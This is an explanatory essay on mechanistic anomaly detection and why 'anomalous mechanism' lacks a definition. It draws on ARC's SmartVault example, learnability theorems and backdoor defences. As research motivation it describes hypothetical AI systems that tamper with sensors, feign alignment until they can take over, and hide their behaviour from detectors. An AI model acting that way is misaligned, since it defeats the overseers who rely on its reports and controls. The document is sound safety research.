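# Why "anomalous mechanism" has no agreed definition, and what that means for mechanistic anomaly detection

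## What does mechanistic anomaly detection ask for, and what is still undefined?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a research problem in AI safety. The aim is to flag inputs on which a model produces its output by a different mechanism from the one it uses on trusted data, even though the output may look ordinary. Trusted data are inputs on which people take the model's behaviour to be normal. "Mechanism" is an informal term for the internal process that turns an input into an output. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of an anomalous mechanism, and they disagree about how much that matters.

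The models in question are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A network takes an input as a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say), combines them using millions or billions of stored numbers called weights, and passes the results through further layers of the same kind until it produces an output. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up following, and it is hard to work out from the weights. An input distribution is the population from which inputs come, with some kinds more common than others. Good results on one distribution do not guarantee good results on another, and a difference between the trusted inputs and those the model receives later is called distribution shift.

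### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the best score from that model.

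The search rewards actions whose predicted video looks good to people, whether or not the diamond is safe. Some action sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others let a robber take it and leave a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond. If the predicted videos match, so do the human judgements. Making sensors or tests report a good result when the underlying state is bad is called measurement tampering. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable planner might fool any set of sensors, and they thought it dangerous in any case to run a system that searches for ways to fool its owners.

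A predictor that correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. To extract that information, the 2021 report first proposed training an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. But two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's internal picture of the room into human terms, and the other reports what a person would believe after watching the video. They agree on every easy case and differ when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, so the training data cannot favour the reporter that translates.

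A year later, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), a post on joint work with Mark Xu, Paul Christiano proposed asking instead why the model predicts a picture of a diamond. ("ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge.) The method starts from cases in which the diamond appeared safe and really was. In these cases, millions of pixels form a very specific pattern, in which several camera angles agree and the diamond hardly moves. The field calls an account of how the weights and inputs produce this pattern an explanation. It need not be readable by humans, but in words it might be roughly that the camera receives light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, so successive frames match.

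If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the frames still match because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. But the explanation no longer holds, because the atoms did not stay where they were. Christiano argued that even a replica correct to the last atom would break the explanation. The explanation relies on the atoms' resistance to small disturbances, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to put everything back. He found it plausible that a robber who leaves the normal explanation intact has not stolen the diamond at all. This idea is attractive, but its meaning depends on what "the explanation still applies" means.

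### The model that waits

The other standard case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because good behaviour serves some further goal, and stops once it can do better by acting against its operators. In Christiano's version, a network is trained to predict videos, but its outputs serve to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts accurately during training because that is how it survives. After deployment, it deliberately gives wrong answers that help a robot rebellion.

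The same parts of the network may be active in training and deployment. Christiano hoped to detect a change in what makes the network's answers vary. In training, they vary with its beliefs about the world, while its choice to report those beliefs honestly stays fixed, but in deployment they vary with its strategy. If a detector caught this change, the operators could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. Christiano conceded that this may not be enough if even a short shutdown does serious harm, or if people cannot judge the flagged case after looking at it.

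In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu argued that the vault and the deceptive model have more in common than researchers had supposed. In the vault, the system keeps the sensor readings good by the wrong means, while the deceptive model may no longer choose actions for their effect on the readings. In both cases, the mechanism by which the AI selects its actions has changed since training. Xu hoped that a test for that change would catch both, without anyone having to specify in advance what deception or tampering looks like.

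However, the test can only detect a change from the mechanism the model used on the trusted data. If the model was already tampering on that data, then tampering is its normal mechanism and the test won't flag it. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's approach, therefore makes the strong assumption that the model does exactly what its developers want on the trusted inputs.

### The task in three parts

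Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, in *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, a series of posts from 2024, set the problem out as a task with three components:

- a function f, in practice usually a neural network, in which to look for anomalies;
- a trusted distribution of inputs, on which f behaves normally by assumption;
- an untrusted distribution, whose inputs may be normal or anomalous.

The person building the detector has f and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have untrusted inputs, but no anomaly labels to show which of those inputs f handled normally, so they cannot simply train a classifier on normal and anomalous examples.

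Christiano's formulation is more mathematical. Let f : X → ℝ combine the model with some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a trusted dataset D, f(x) varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x\*, the problem is to determine how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] is due to the "normal reasons" that explain the variation on D, and how much is due to something new. All the terms in this problem have standard meanings except "reasons".

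One of his toy problems uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. A 100 × 100 grid has one sensor at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75), and a model is trained to predict their readings. In the trusted data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. In the untrusted data, two separate gliders sometimes hit the two sensors with the same delay. The readings are identical in both cases, so the detector has to use the model's computation to tell them apart.

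That example involves no deception, and the task does not require any. Christiano also suggested testing detectors on language models that write about a character screaming, sometimes because the model represents the character as scared and sometimes as excited. An anomalous mechanism is one that differs from the usual mechanism, and it may or may not be bad. The safety case for the method depends on anomalous and bad mechanisms coinciding often enough for the method to be useful.

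### Unusual inputs, outputs and mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection is much older than the mechanistic kind. Xu gave the example of a factory that measures its widgets and sets aside any that are more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The inspector doesn't need to know what a bad widget is, only that the average widget is good. Out-of-distribution detection applies the same idea to a model's inputs and flags those that look unlike its training data. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks instead for outliers in how f handles an input. Christiano observed that a model can behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on a strange one. People easily confuse the two problems, so *MAD Agenda*, a proposal for research on mechanistic anomaly detection, begins its definition with a warning against doing so.

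A program with one rarely used "if" branch shows how an unusual mechanism differs from an unusual input or output. Suppose the program approves invoices by comparing each one with the matching order, but someone has added a line that approves any invoice from supplier 40718 without the comparison. An invoice from that supplier looks like any other, and "approved" is the program's most common output. Only the way the program reaches that output is unusual. An invoice for ten times the largest sum on record is an odd input, but the program compares it with its order as usual, so a mechanistic detector should not flag it. (Xu made the same point about a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen.) Screening inputs for novelty would not sort these cases correctly, because new supplier numbers appear all the time and 40718 differs from them only in how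 the program handles it.

One could tell which branch a program took by recording which lines ran. This does not work for an ordinary neural network, where every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. Only the numbers differ, and they differ between almost any two inputs. A hidden branch will appear, if at all, as a pattern in the activations, and someone has to decide which patterns count as a different mechanism.

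Even when the branch in a model's mechanism is visible, people can disagree about whether taking it is anomalous. Filan described a model that checks the date every day and plans to behave well until day 50, then take over. Suppose training covers the first 40 days and deployment runs to day 60. Filan doubted that the takeover would count as a mechanistic anomaly, since the model is running the same check it always ran. Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training must include the claim that the check always comes out the same way, and that claim is false on day 50. He granted that this reasoning proves rather a lot, since it would also flag a model whose training data all carried earlier dates the first time it saw the year 2024.

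How serious this problem is depends on how the trusted and untrusted inputs are related. Xu argued that if both come from the same distribution, the detector can simply flag everything it has not seen before. With a million trusted samples, the rate of false positives (harmless cases flagged as anomalous) should be on the order of one in a million, and more samples would lower it further. Filan was not fully persuaded, because even a fixed distribution contains rare events that the model should respond to. Under distribution shift, this policy clearly fails, because harmless new cases arrive constantly and the detector needs some principle for deciding which new cases matter.

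### The missing definition

Christiano wrote in 2022 that he and his colleagues did not yet have "an adequate notion of 'explanation'", and that the post was meant to show why they wanted one. ARC's own candidate uses heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof and that further considerations can revise. A full definition would have to settle what counts as an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted data, and also when a new case falls under that explanation. Settling the first would not automatically settle the second. For example, Xu and Filan agreed completely about what the day-50 model does but could still differ over whether it had done anything new.

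In 2024, Jenner and colleagues wrote that there was still no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one was "arguably the biggest part of the problem". They made this remark in parentheses, without arguing for it, in a post meant to recruit people for experiments. They proposed to go ahead without a definition, and conceded that what counts as an anomaly therefore rests on intuitive judgement. They hoped a standard collection of example problems would partly make up for this, and suggested that theory might later provide a crisper definition.

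The gap remained in 2026. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave his own view of the programme in the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He described the hope that anyone who understands why a model gets a low loss (a good score on its training objective) can also tell when it gets one for the wrong reasons. Winer thought this was sensible enough in English, but he reported that nobody had turned it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or offered serious evidence for it. He could not say how the detection would work and did not get the sense that anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic.

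Winer also admitted that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The term is usually explained as a rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour, of the whole model or any part of it, resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, for instance, one cannot conclude from a low loss on 100 random inputs that a model's average loss is low. The rule can be used to judge estimation methods, but it does not define when two outputs are produced by the same mechanism.

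Christiano returned to ARC as executive director later in 2026, and his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, also leaves this undefined. In a footnote, he says that explanations of a model's regularities will help define training objectives in terms of what causes those regularities. He adds that ARC hasn't spent much time working this out recently, and refers readers to an old post for the intuition.

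Researchers outside ARC have continued to propose definitions. *MAD Agenda* offers mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, a 2026 conference paper, measures how well samples from a trusted set explain a model's output, and treats a failure to explain it as the sign of an anomaly. This definition is precise enough to compute, but a good benchmark score would not by itself show that it captures what Christiano meant by a "different reason".

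## Why does the lack of anomaly labels make detection an unsupervised problem?

If the owners of the SmartVault had anomaly labels for a few thousand past cases, they could build a detector without defining an anomalous mechanism. They would train a classifier to reproduce the labels from the predictor's activations, then test it on labelled cases they had held back. This is supervised learning, in which the learner gets inputs paired with the right answers and looks for a rule that also gives right answers on new inputs from the same source. The classifier can learn from the examples what the labellers mean by "anomalous", even if the labellers cannot define it.

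The builder of a mechanistic anomaly detector has no such pairs, which Jenner and colleagues call one of the key challenges of the field.

"Unsupervised" slightly overstates the difficulty, because the trusted data are all labelled as normal. If the builder has only trusted data, mechanistic anomaly detection is a form of one-class learning, or novelty detection, in which the learner sees examples of a single class and must recognise whatever falls outside it. It becomes positive-unlabelled learning when the builder also has untrusted inputs, which serve as unlabelled examples from both classes.

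### Two labellings of the same cases

Suppose the predictor forecasts a video of a safe diamond in each of 1,000 untrusted cases from the vault. In 900 of them, the actions resemble those in the trusted data. In 70, the machinery includes a kind of drill that never appeared in the trusted data. In the other 30, a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of the diamond. Most people would call the screen cases anomalous and the drill cases a harmless novelty.

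Suppose the labels were swapped, so that the drill cases counted as anomalous and the screen cases as normal. The swapped labels would seem perverse to anyone who knows what the camera is for, but the detector's data don't include that information. On one reasonable view, the new label for the drill is correct, because the model must use what it has learnt about drills to predict what the drill does, and it never needed that knowledge on the trusted data.

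The swap leaves the detector's data unchanged, including the trusted and untrusted samples, the weights of f, and its activations on every case. An algorithm therefore returns the same flags under both labelings (or, if it uses random numbers, the same flags with the same probabilities). If it flags exactly the 30 screen cases, it is perfect under the original labels, but under the swapped labels it misses all 70 anomalies and raises 30 false alarms. No algorithm can be right both times unless someone adds an assumption that distinguishes the two situations.

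Examining f's internals doesn't remove the problem. Drills and screens probably produce different activations, so a detector might well separate the cases cleanly into three groups, but it would still need a basis for flagging one small group and not the other.

A cautious builder could flag all 100 new cases. This catches every anomaly under either labelling, but 70 of the 100 flags are false positives if only the screen counts as anomalous, and 30 are if only the drill does. A detector that doesn't distinguish a drill from a screen can still have a high AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. If it gives all 100 new cases the same high score and the other 900 the same low score, and ties count as half, its AUROC is about 0.96 under the original labels and 0.98 under the swapped ones.

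### What unlabelled cases can reveal

Let P be the distribution of trusted inputs and Q the distribution of untrusted ones. Q is a mixture of normal cases, with distribution P′, and anomalous cases, with distribution A:

Q = (1 − α)P′ + αA

Here α is the share of untrusted cases that are anomalous. The builder can estimate P and Q from samples, but doesn't know α, P′ or A. Even if each group of vault cases gets a single label and the 900 familiar cases are all normal, four different labellings fit the same Q.

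| What counts as anomalous | α | Share of drill or screen cases among the normal ones |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 3% | 7.2% |
| Drill only | 7% | 3.2% |
| Both | 10% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

Detection is much easier if there is no distribution shift (P′ = P), because Xu's policy of flagging everything new then works. The trusted data contain no drills or screens, so normal untrusted cases can't contain them either. The only possible labelling therefore counts both as anomalous.

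The same reasoning gives a general bound on α. For any set S of inputs, the anomalous part of the mixture cannot contribute a negative amount, so Q(S) ≥ (1 − α)P(S). If P(S) is above zero, it follows that

α ≥ 1 − Q(S)/P(S)

The builder can try many sets S and keep the highest lower bound on α. For example, suppose S contains the familiar cases, which make up all of the trusted data and 90% of the untrusted data. Then α must be at least 10%.

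This is only a lower bound. Some of the 900 familiar-looking cases could also be anomalous, perhaps because a robber left a perfect replica, and then α is higher. Even α = 1 with A = Q satisfies the formula. To find α exactly, the builder needs a further assumption, for example that anomalous cases never resemble one particular kind of trusted input. Then A(S) is zero for that kind of input, and the bound becomes an equality.

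If P′ = P, a builder can also rank individual cases by how likely they are to be anomalous. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an untrusted case x is anomalous is 1 − (1 − α)P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities (or densities) of x under the trusted and untrusted distributions. This probability rises with Q(x)/P(x), which the builder can estimate by training an ordinary classifier to tell trusted inputs from untrusted ones. The classifier's labels need no annotation, because the builder already knows which set each input came from. With enough data, the resulting ranking is as good as any ranking based on the inputs can be, and it doesn't require a definition of an anomaly.

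Both results fail under distribution shift. Suppose half of the trusted cases were by day and half at night. The untrusted cases are all normal, but the guards have changed their shifts, so 80% are by day and 20% at night. If S is the set of night cases, Q(S)/P(S) is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The bound then puts α at 60% or more, though the true value is zero. The classifier would rank the day cases as the most suspicious. New kinds of normal case, such as the drill and the screen, would get the highest possible suspicion, because P(x) is zero for them.

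Owners can reduce the shift by collecting a broader trusted set, but this requires checking more cases, and they are least likely to include those where tampering is hardest to rule out. Jenner and colleagues list the amount of shift, and whether untrusted data are available, among the ways detection problems differ in difficulty. They propose experiments to find out which differences matter most.

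### Low density depends on the coordinates

Another approach is to use only the trusted data and flag whatever is improbable under P. For a continuous quantity, every exact value has probability zero, so the detector has to use probability density, which measures how concentrated probability is around a value. But density changes with the scale used to record the quantity.

If x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is more unusual than another. Recording y = x² instead loses no information, because x is the square root of y. But the density of y is 1/(2√y), which is 5 at x = 0.1 (y = 0.01) and 0.5 at x = 1 (y = 1). The densities differ because squaring squeezes small numbers together and spreads larger ones apart. A detector that flags any density below 0.6 would flag nothing if it used x, but if it used y, it would flag every case with x above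 about 0.83, which is a sixth of them.

An invertible change of coordinates g divides the density at x by the factor by which g stretches volume near x. Converting metres to feet stretches volume equally everywhere, so it doesn't change how cases rank by density. The layers of a neural network apply nonlinear steps that stretch some regions more than others, so a detector fitted to one layer's activations can rank the same cases differently from a detector fitted to the next layer's.

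Image models trained to estimate densities often failed to recognise images from a different dataset as outliers, and many researchers blamed inaccurate estimates. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) assumed a perfect estimate and proposed the modest requirement that, with unlimited data, a detector should classify a case the same way whichever of two equivalent descriptions it receives.

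Methods based on density break this rule badly. For almost any set of scores for the cases, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density at each case equal its score, as long as the scores vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. Changing a single coordinate is enough, even if the input has thousands. A change of coordinates can also make the density the same everywhere, so that a density detector can't tell any case from another.

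This problem remains even when a method fixes the overall distribution in advance, as many do by training a network to turn its inputs into a standard bell-shaped distribution. Le Lan and Dinh proved that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Roughly, the construction rotates a small region around the midpoint between the two points, turning it less and less towards the edge, so that the points swap places but the distribution over the region stays the same.

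Le Lan and Dinh argued that people rarely justify their choice of coordinates, although they acknowledged that people also rarely tamper with input features to fool a detector. Camera settings and image processing, for example, determine what a pixel value means, for reasons unrelated to anomalies. They built an image of mostly near-black pixels, with a few white ones that a person would notice at once. White and near-black have about the same density, because the near-black pixels are spread over a much larger range of colours. The density test flags a particular dark grey instead. Their theorems cover continuous quantities, so they apply to activations but not directly to text, although Le Lan and Dinh expected similar problems from arbitrary choices about how to divide text into units.

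A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. But the builder then has to supply the second density, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh cite concurrent work showing that no test beats chance against an unspecified outlier distribution. If the builder uses the untrusted distribution Q as the second density, the result is the ratio from the mixture formula, which treats the drill and the screen alike.

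### What can a detector learn from normal examples alone?

Learning theory offers a more general way to study the problem. A theorist fixes the range of situations a learner might face, then asks whether any algorithm, given enough data, does nearly as well as possible in all of them. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to detecting inputs that come from a different distribution from the training data, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version. In their setting, the learner trains only on normal inputs and then faces a mixture of normal and anomalous ones in unknown proportions. The normal inputs in the mixture have the same distribution as the training data, so P′ = P.

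Fang and colleagues proved that no detection algorithm succeeds if normal and anomalous inputs can have any distributions. Where the two distributions overlap, the best classification of an input depends on how common anomalies are there, and a detector cannot learn that from normal examples.

Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. In supervised learning, enough labelled data will do if the set of available classifiers has a finite VC dimension, as it generally does for ordinary neural networks. VC dimension measures the set's flexibility by the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Fang and colleagues showed that under mild conditions, a finite VC dimension isn't enough for detection. They obtained similar results when they judged detectors by AUROC instead of error rate, and concluded that people should not expect one detection algorithm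 to work everywhere.

They also found situations in which detection is learnable. For example, if there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, learnability depends on whether each one has a single classifier that does nearly as well as possible both on the normal inputs and against every anomaly distribution that might come with them. The drill and the screen do not meet a similar condition, because no single detector is nearly perfect under both labellings.

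*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. It lets the learner use any classifier and allows the amount of data needed to vary from one situation to another. Detection can still be impossible, even when normal and anomalous inputs never overlap. Infinitely many situations fit any finite sample, and a detector that guards against all of them must flag a large share of normal inputs.

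They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever some available classifier makes no errors. In their counterexample, each classifier accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The VC dimension is 1, the lowest nonzero value, but normal examples cannot show which number is the exception.

One of their results is that if nothing is known except that the two kinds of input don't overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are anomalous. When 3% of inputs are anomalous, this limit is 2.91%, which is only slightly below the 3% error rate of a detector that never flags anything.

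Stronger assumptions make detection possible again. Suppose the builder knows that every anomalous input is more than some distance τ from every normal one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an anomaly, and it makes fewer false alarms as the sample grows. Garov and Chaudhuri give similar guarantees when normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap and the density of either is smooth to a known degree. They suggest that detectors may work well in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

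But distance also depends on the choice of representation. Two images may differ in nearly every pixel and still produce almost the same activations. The assumption that anomalies are far from normal data may therefore hold in one representation and fail in another.

These theorems don't directly apply to mechanistic anomaly detection, because they concern unusual inputs and assume a learner that never sees the unlabelled mixture. A builder with untrusted inputs has more data, but usually also faces distribution shift, which the theorems exclude. In the vault example, the harm from the shift outweighs the benefit of the extra data, because the builder can learn from the untrusted inputs that drills and screens exist, but not which to flag.

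In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. They used four image classifiers and three sets of unfamiliar images. When they kept only the features most useful for recognising a given unfamiliar set, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples from that set, and in one of the classifiers, the features that worked best for one set made detection worse on the other two. The activations often held useful information, but without examples of the unfamiliar images there was no way to tell which features to use.

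In another test, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then checked whether a detector could use its features to recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because the classifier had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats. This is a failure of out-of-distribution detection, but it may be the right result for mechanistic anomaly detection. If the network processes a dog exactly as it processes a cat, its mechanism has not changed, even though its output is wrong.

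### Backdoors and ordinary features

With backdoors, it seems the facts should settle what is anomalous, because someone put the backdoor there. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a small red square, to a few training images and labels them all "dog". The trained model then classifies any image with a red square as a dog. Many defences work by detecting the altered images as outliers in the training set.

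In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every altered picture still showed a cat and still had the label "cat", but the trained model tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it.

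In another example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball" whatever else the picture shows. The classifier learnt this from ordinary photographs in unaltered training data, but an attacker could exploit it just like a planted trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues then identified what each existing defence assumes. Some assume that altered and clean examples form separate groups in the network's activations, but an attacker who knows this can design a trigger that keeps them together. Others assume the trigger is small, but the hat is not. Others assume that training on altered examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, but attacks that leave the labels correct can get around that. Others assume that natural features appear in more examples than the attacker can alter, but real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

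Their own defence also needs an assumption, but they state it openly: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with the feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. If the trigger is not the strongest feature, some other feature would make a better trigger, and they see no reason for a defence to look for the weaker one. Using this definition, they built a detection algorithm, proved guarantees for it and showed that it worked against a range of standard attacks.

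The definition settles the matter partly by replacing the question of whether a feature was planted with whether it is the strongest in the dataset. If a natural feature such as the tennis ball were the strongest, the algorithm would flag it. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because an attacker could use a natural feature as well as a planted one, but someone looking only for deliberate sabotage would consider it a false positive.

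Their setting is harder than mechanistic anomaly detection in one respect, because the defender has no trusted examples. With a trusted set that contained no hats, the defender could tell that hats are new. But every other object missing from the set would also be new, so the builder would face the same problem as with the drill and the screen.

A definition of "anomalous mechanism" would break that tie, because at most one of the two labellings would agree with it. It would be a rule for deciding, from the model, the trusted data and a new case, whether the model handled that case normally. In the vault example, the rule might class the drill as normal because the diamond's safety still explains the predicted picture, and the screen as anomalous because the diamond's safety no longer explains it. Anomaly labels provide the same information one case at a time, and even a few real or artificial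 ones would help. Without any labels, the builder has to get that information from an assumption about what makes two outputs happen for the same reason.

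## When are two outputs produced for the same reason?

Two outputs can have the same reason under one correct description of a model and different reasons under another. Take the language model that writes one story in which a character screams from fear and another in which a character screams from excitement. If the model works out what a character feels and then picks an action to match, both screams come from that one process. But fear and excitement may activate different features inside the network, and under a description that includes those features, the screams come from two processes. Both descriptions can be true, and they differ in grain, which is how much detail they include about the computation.

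The scream is one of several test cases in Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center. In each, a model can show the same behaviour through either of two mechanisms.

| Behaviour | One mechanism | Another mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story gets a factual question wrong | The model doesn't know the answer | The model thinks the character doesn't know, or would lie |
| A person gives the same answer to two versions of a question | The model recognises that the question is the same | The model happens to give the same answer twice |
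| The model says "yes" when asked whether at least one of two claims is true | It thinks the first claim is true | It thinks the second claim is true |
| The model puts one event at 12:03pm and another at 12:04pm | It thinks they were a minute apart | It thinks the second was due almost exactly 24 hours after the first |

Few people would say that the two routes to 12:04pm are the same, but the "or" case is less clear. A model that checks both claims and then applies the usual rule for "or" follows one procedure whichever claim is true, yet Christiano lists this as two mechanisms. Someone checking a model for honesty would want to separate the two kinds of wrong answer, but might not care which claim made the model say "yes".

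Whether two outputs were produced for the same reason becomes a trivial question if reasons are described too broadly or too finely. Christiano pointed out that, in one sense, a model predicts that a diamond will stay put because training fitted the model to reality, where diamonds stay put. That reason covers every prediction the model makes, including its predictions of tampered footage. He set it aside because the weights alone determine what the model does, so it should be possible to explain the behaviour without mentioning training. At the other extreme, a description that lists every activation gives nearly every output its own mechanism. A useful definition has to fall somewhere in between. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three major challenges in ARC's plan, one of which is checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour is "because of" a given explanation.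 The other two are defining explanations and finding them.

Knowing more about the computation does not always help. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the example of the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes whichever a one picks, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

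A number n passes for every a exactly when no prime divides it twice and, for each prime p that divides n, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime n meets this condition because its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 divides n − 1. The number 561 meets it because its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, and 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. So 7 and 561 pass for the same reason if "reason" means the general condition, but for different reasons if it means the way each number meets that condition. No further fact about either number would settle which description to use. The ARC post treats them as different mechanisms, but it also warns that nobody has said precisely what "distinct mechanisms" means, and that people may therefore gerrymander the categories to avoid an awkward example.

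### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

Philosophers who study explanation in biology and neuroscience have met the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, most of them hold that a mechanism exists only relative to a phenomenon, meaning something it does. The kidney, for example, is part of both the mechanism that regulates blood pressure and the one that controls the balance of water and salts. Each mechanism includes only what is relevant to its phenomenon. People choose the phenomenon according to their interests, but what is relevant to it depends on the facts.

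It is harder to say when two mechanisms are the same. Some of these philosophers argue that there is "no uniquely correct grain of abstraction" at which to decide this. Others describe several equally well-founded ways to sort mechanisms into types, such as by their parts, how those parts are organised or how the mechanism arose. Whether two cases belong to the same type then depends on which type one cares about, but once that is settled, the question has a factual answer.

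The causal structure of the world does offer some guidance. The economist Herbert Simon proposed dividing a system into groups of parts that interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside the group. Evolved systems often divide well this way, and someone who ignores the divisions will struggle to find simple generalisations. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as good advice that people may ignore.

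A detector's builder can specify the phenomenon, for example that the camera shows a diamond. This rules out differences that have no effect on the picture, but it doesn't settle how finely to distinguish the mechanisms that produce it. A biologist can make that choice after examining the cases and revise it later, but the detector's builder has to make it in advance, for unseen cases that may include an adversary's best attempt to look normal.

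### When the grain is too fine

Christiano described three causal paths by which the diamond in the vault can appear safe:

1. Nobody tries to steal it.
2. Someone tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops them.
3. Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors.

The owners want the detector to accept the first two and flag the third. Suppose the trusted data contains no attempted robberies. Christiano thought a detector could probably distinguish tampering from a successful defence, but he feared it could also distinguish a successful defence from an ordinary day. It would then be as likely to flag a creative defence as a faked picture.

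Adding robberies to the trusted data helps only with the kinds of robbery included. Suppose a robber builds a swarm of nanobots, robots too small to see, to lift the diamond off its pedestal. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. If the trusted data contain no nanobots, did the diamond stay in the vault for the usual reason? A former ARC researcher who raised this case found it hard to believe that any boundary would class the nanobot battle as normal and sensor tampering as anomalous.

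He also expected false positives from much more ordinary events, such as a robber bringing a slightly different drill. Some of his colleagues thought only far stranger events would cause trouble. He wasn't sure this counted as a disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm, or even a sketch of one, whose behaviour they could predict.

Distinguishing mechanisms too finely can cause false positives even without any distribution shift. Christiano imagined a model with a billion different ways of representing that objects stay where they are, each accounting for a billionth of the trusted cases. Suppose the diamond now appears safe because of type 79,927,168. If the builder allows for a one-in-a-billion share of undetected tampering in the trusted data, this harmless mechanism is as rare as tampering might be, and the detector can't tell them apart by how much of the trusted data each explains.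 One of Christiano's remedies is cleaner trusted data, which would justify a smaller allowance. The builder could also group the billion types together as "objects stay where they are", but would then need a reason to leave tampering out of the group.

Some uses of detection can tolerate such mistakes. Christiano suggested that when the worry is a deceptive model, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people look at it. He also thought that a system barred from some new methods could still do things no human could, as long as the diamond reached the camera by the normal mechanism. The mistakes could do more harm in an emergency. In the interview with Filan (2023), Xu gave the example of a meteor on course to kill everyone. An AI system would have to do something unprecedented to deflect it. The operators would want a detector to allow this, but to stop a system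 that used the meteor as a distraction to start a rebellion.

Xu's answer was to leave out the planner and apply the detector only to the part that predicts the result of an action and the part that checks for a diamond in the predicted picture. Suppose the system protected the diamond in training by building walls, and then the devil appears and will leave the diamond alone only if the system beats him at chess. Planning a chess game may well use a new mechanism. The owners would accept this, because they are happy for the diamond to be in the vault "for any reason", as long as it appears on camera "for the normal reason".

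Filan asked how anyone would separate these parts inside a single trained network, since that seems close to the problem of finding mechanisms. Xu said he preferred to assume a convenient structure first and deal with real networks later. He agreed that, even with the planner removed, winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building a wall, because the predictor also has to represent how the action keeps the diamond safe. The detector therefore needs a way to ignore everything that happens before "the diamond is safe" and examine only what happens after it.

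### When the grain is too coarse

A more general description would count the chess game as normal. Someone learning a new board game has never thought about that game before, but still reasons in broadly the same way. Filan objected that a description this general would also cover a model that is always waiting until it can take over, because on the day it attacks, it is still doing what it always did.

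The former ARC researcher made a similar point about a scheming, or deceptively aligned, model. If such a model always does whatever will gain it the most power in the long run, then it helps its operators in training and attacks them later for the same reason. The model may even have taken small subversive actions in training that nobody noticed, in which case the attack differs less from the trusted data than it seems to.

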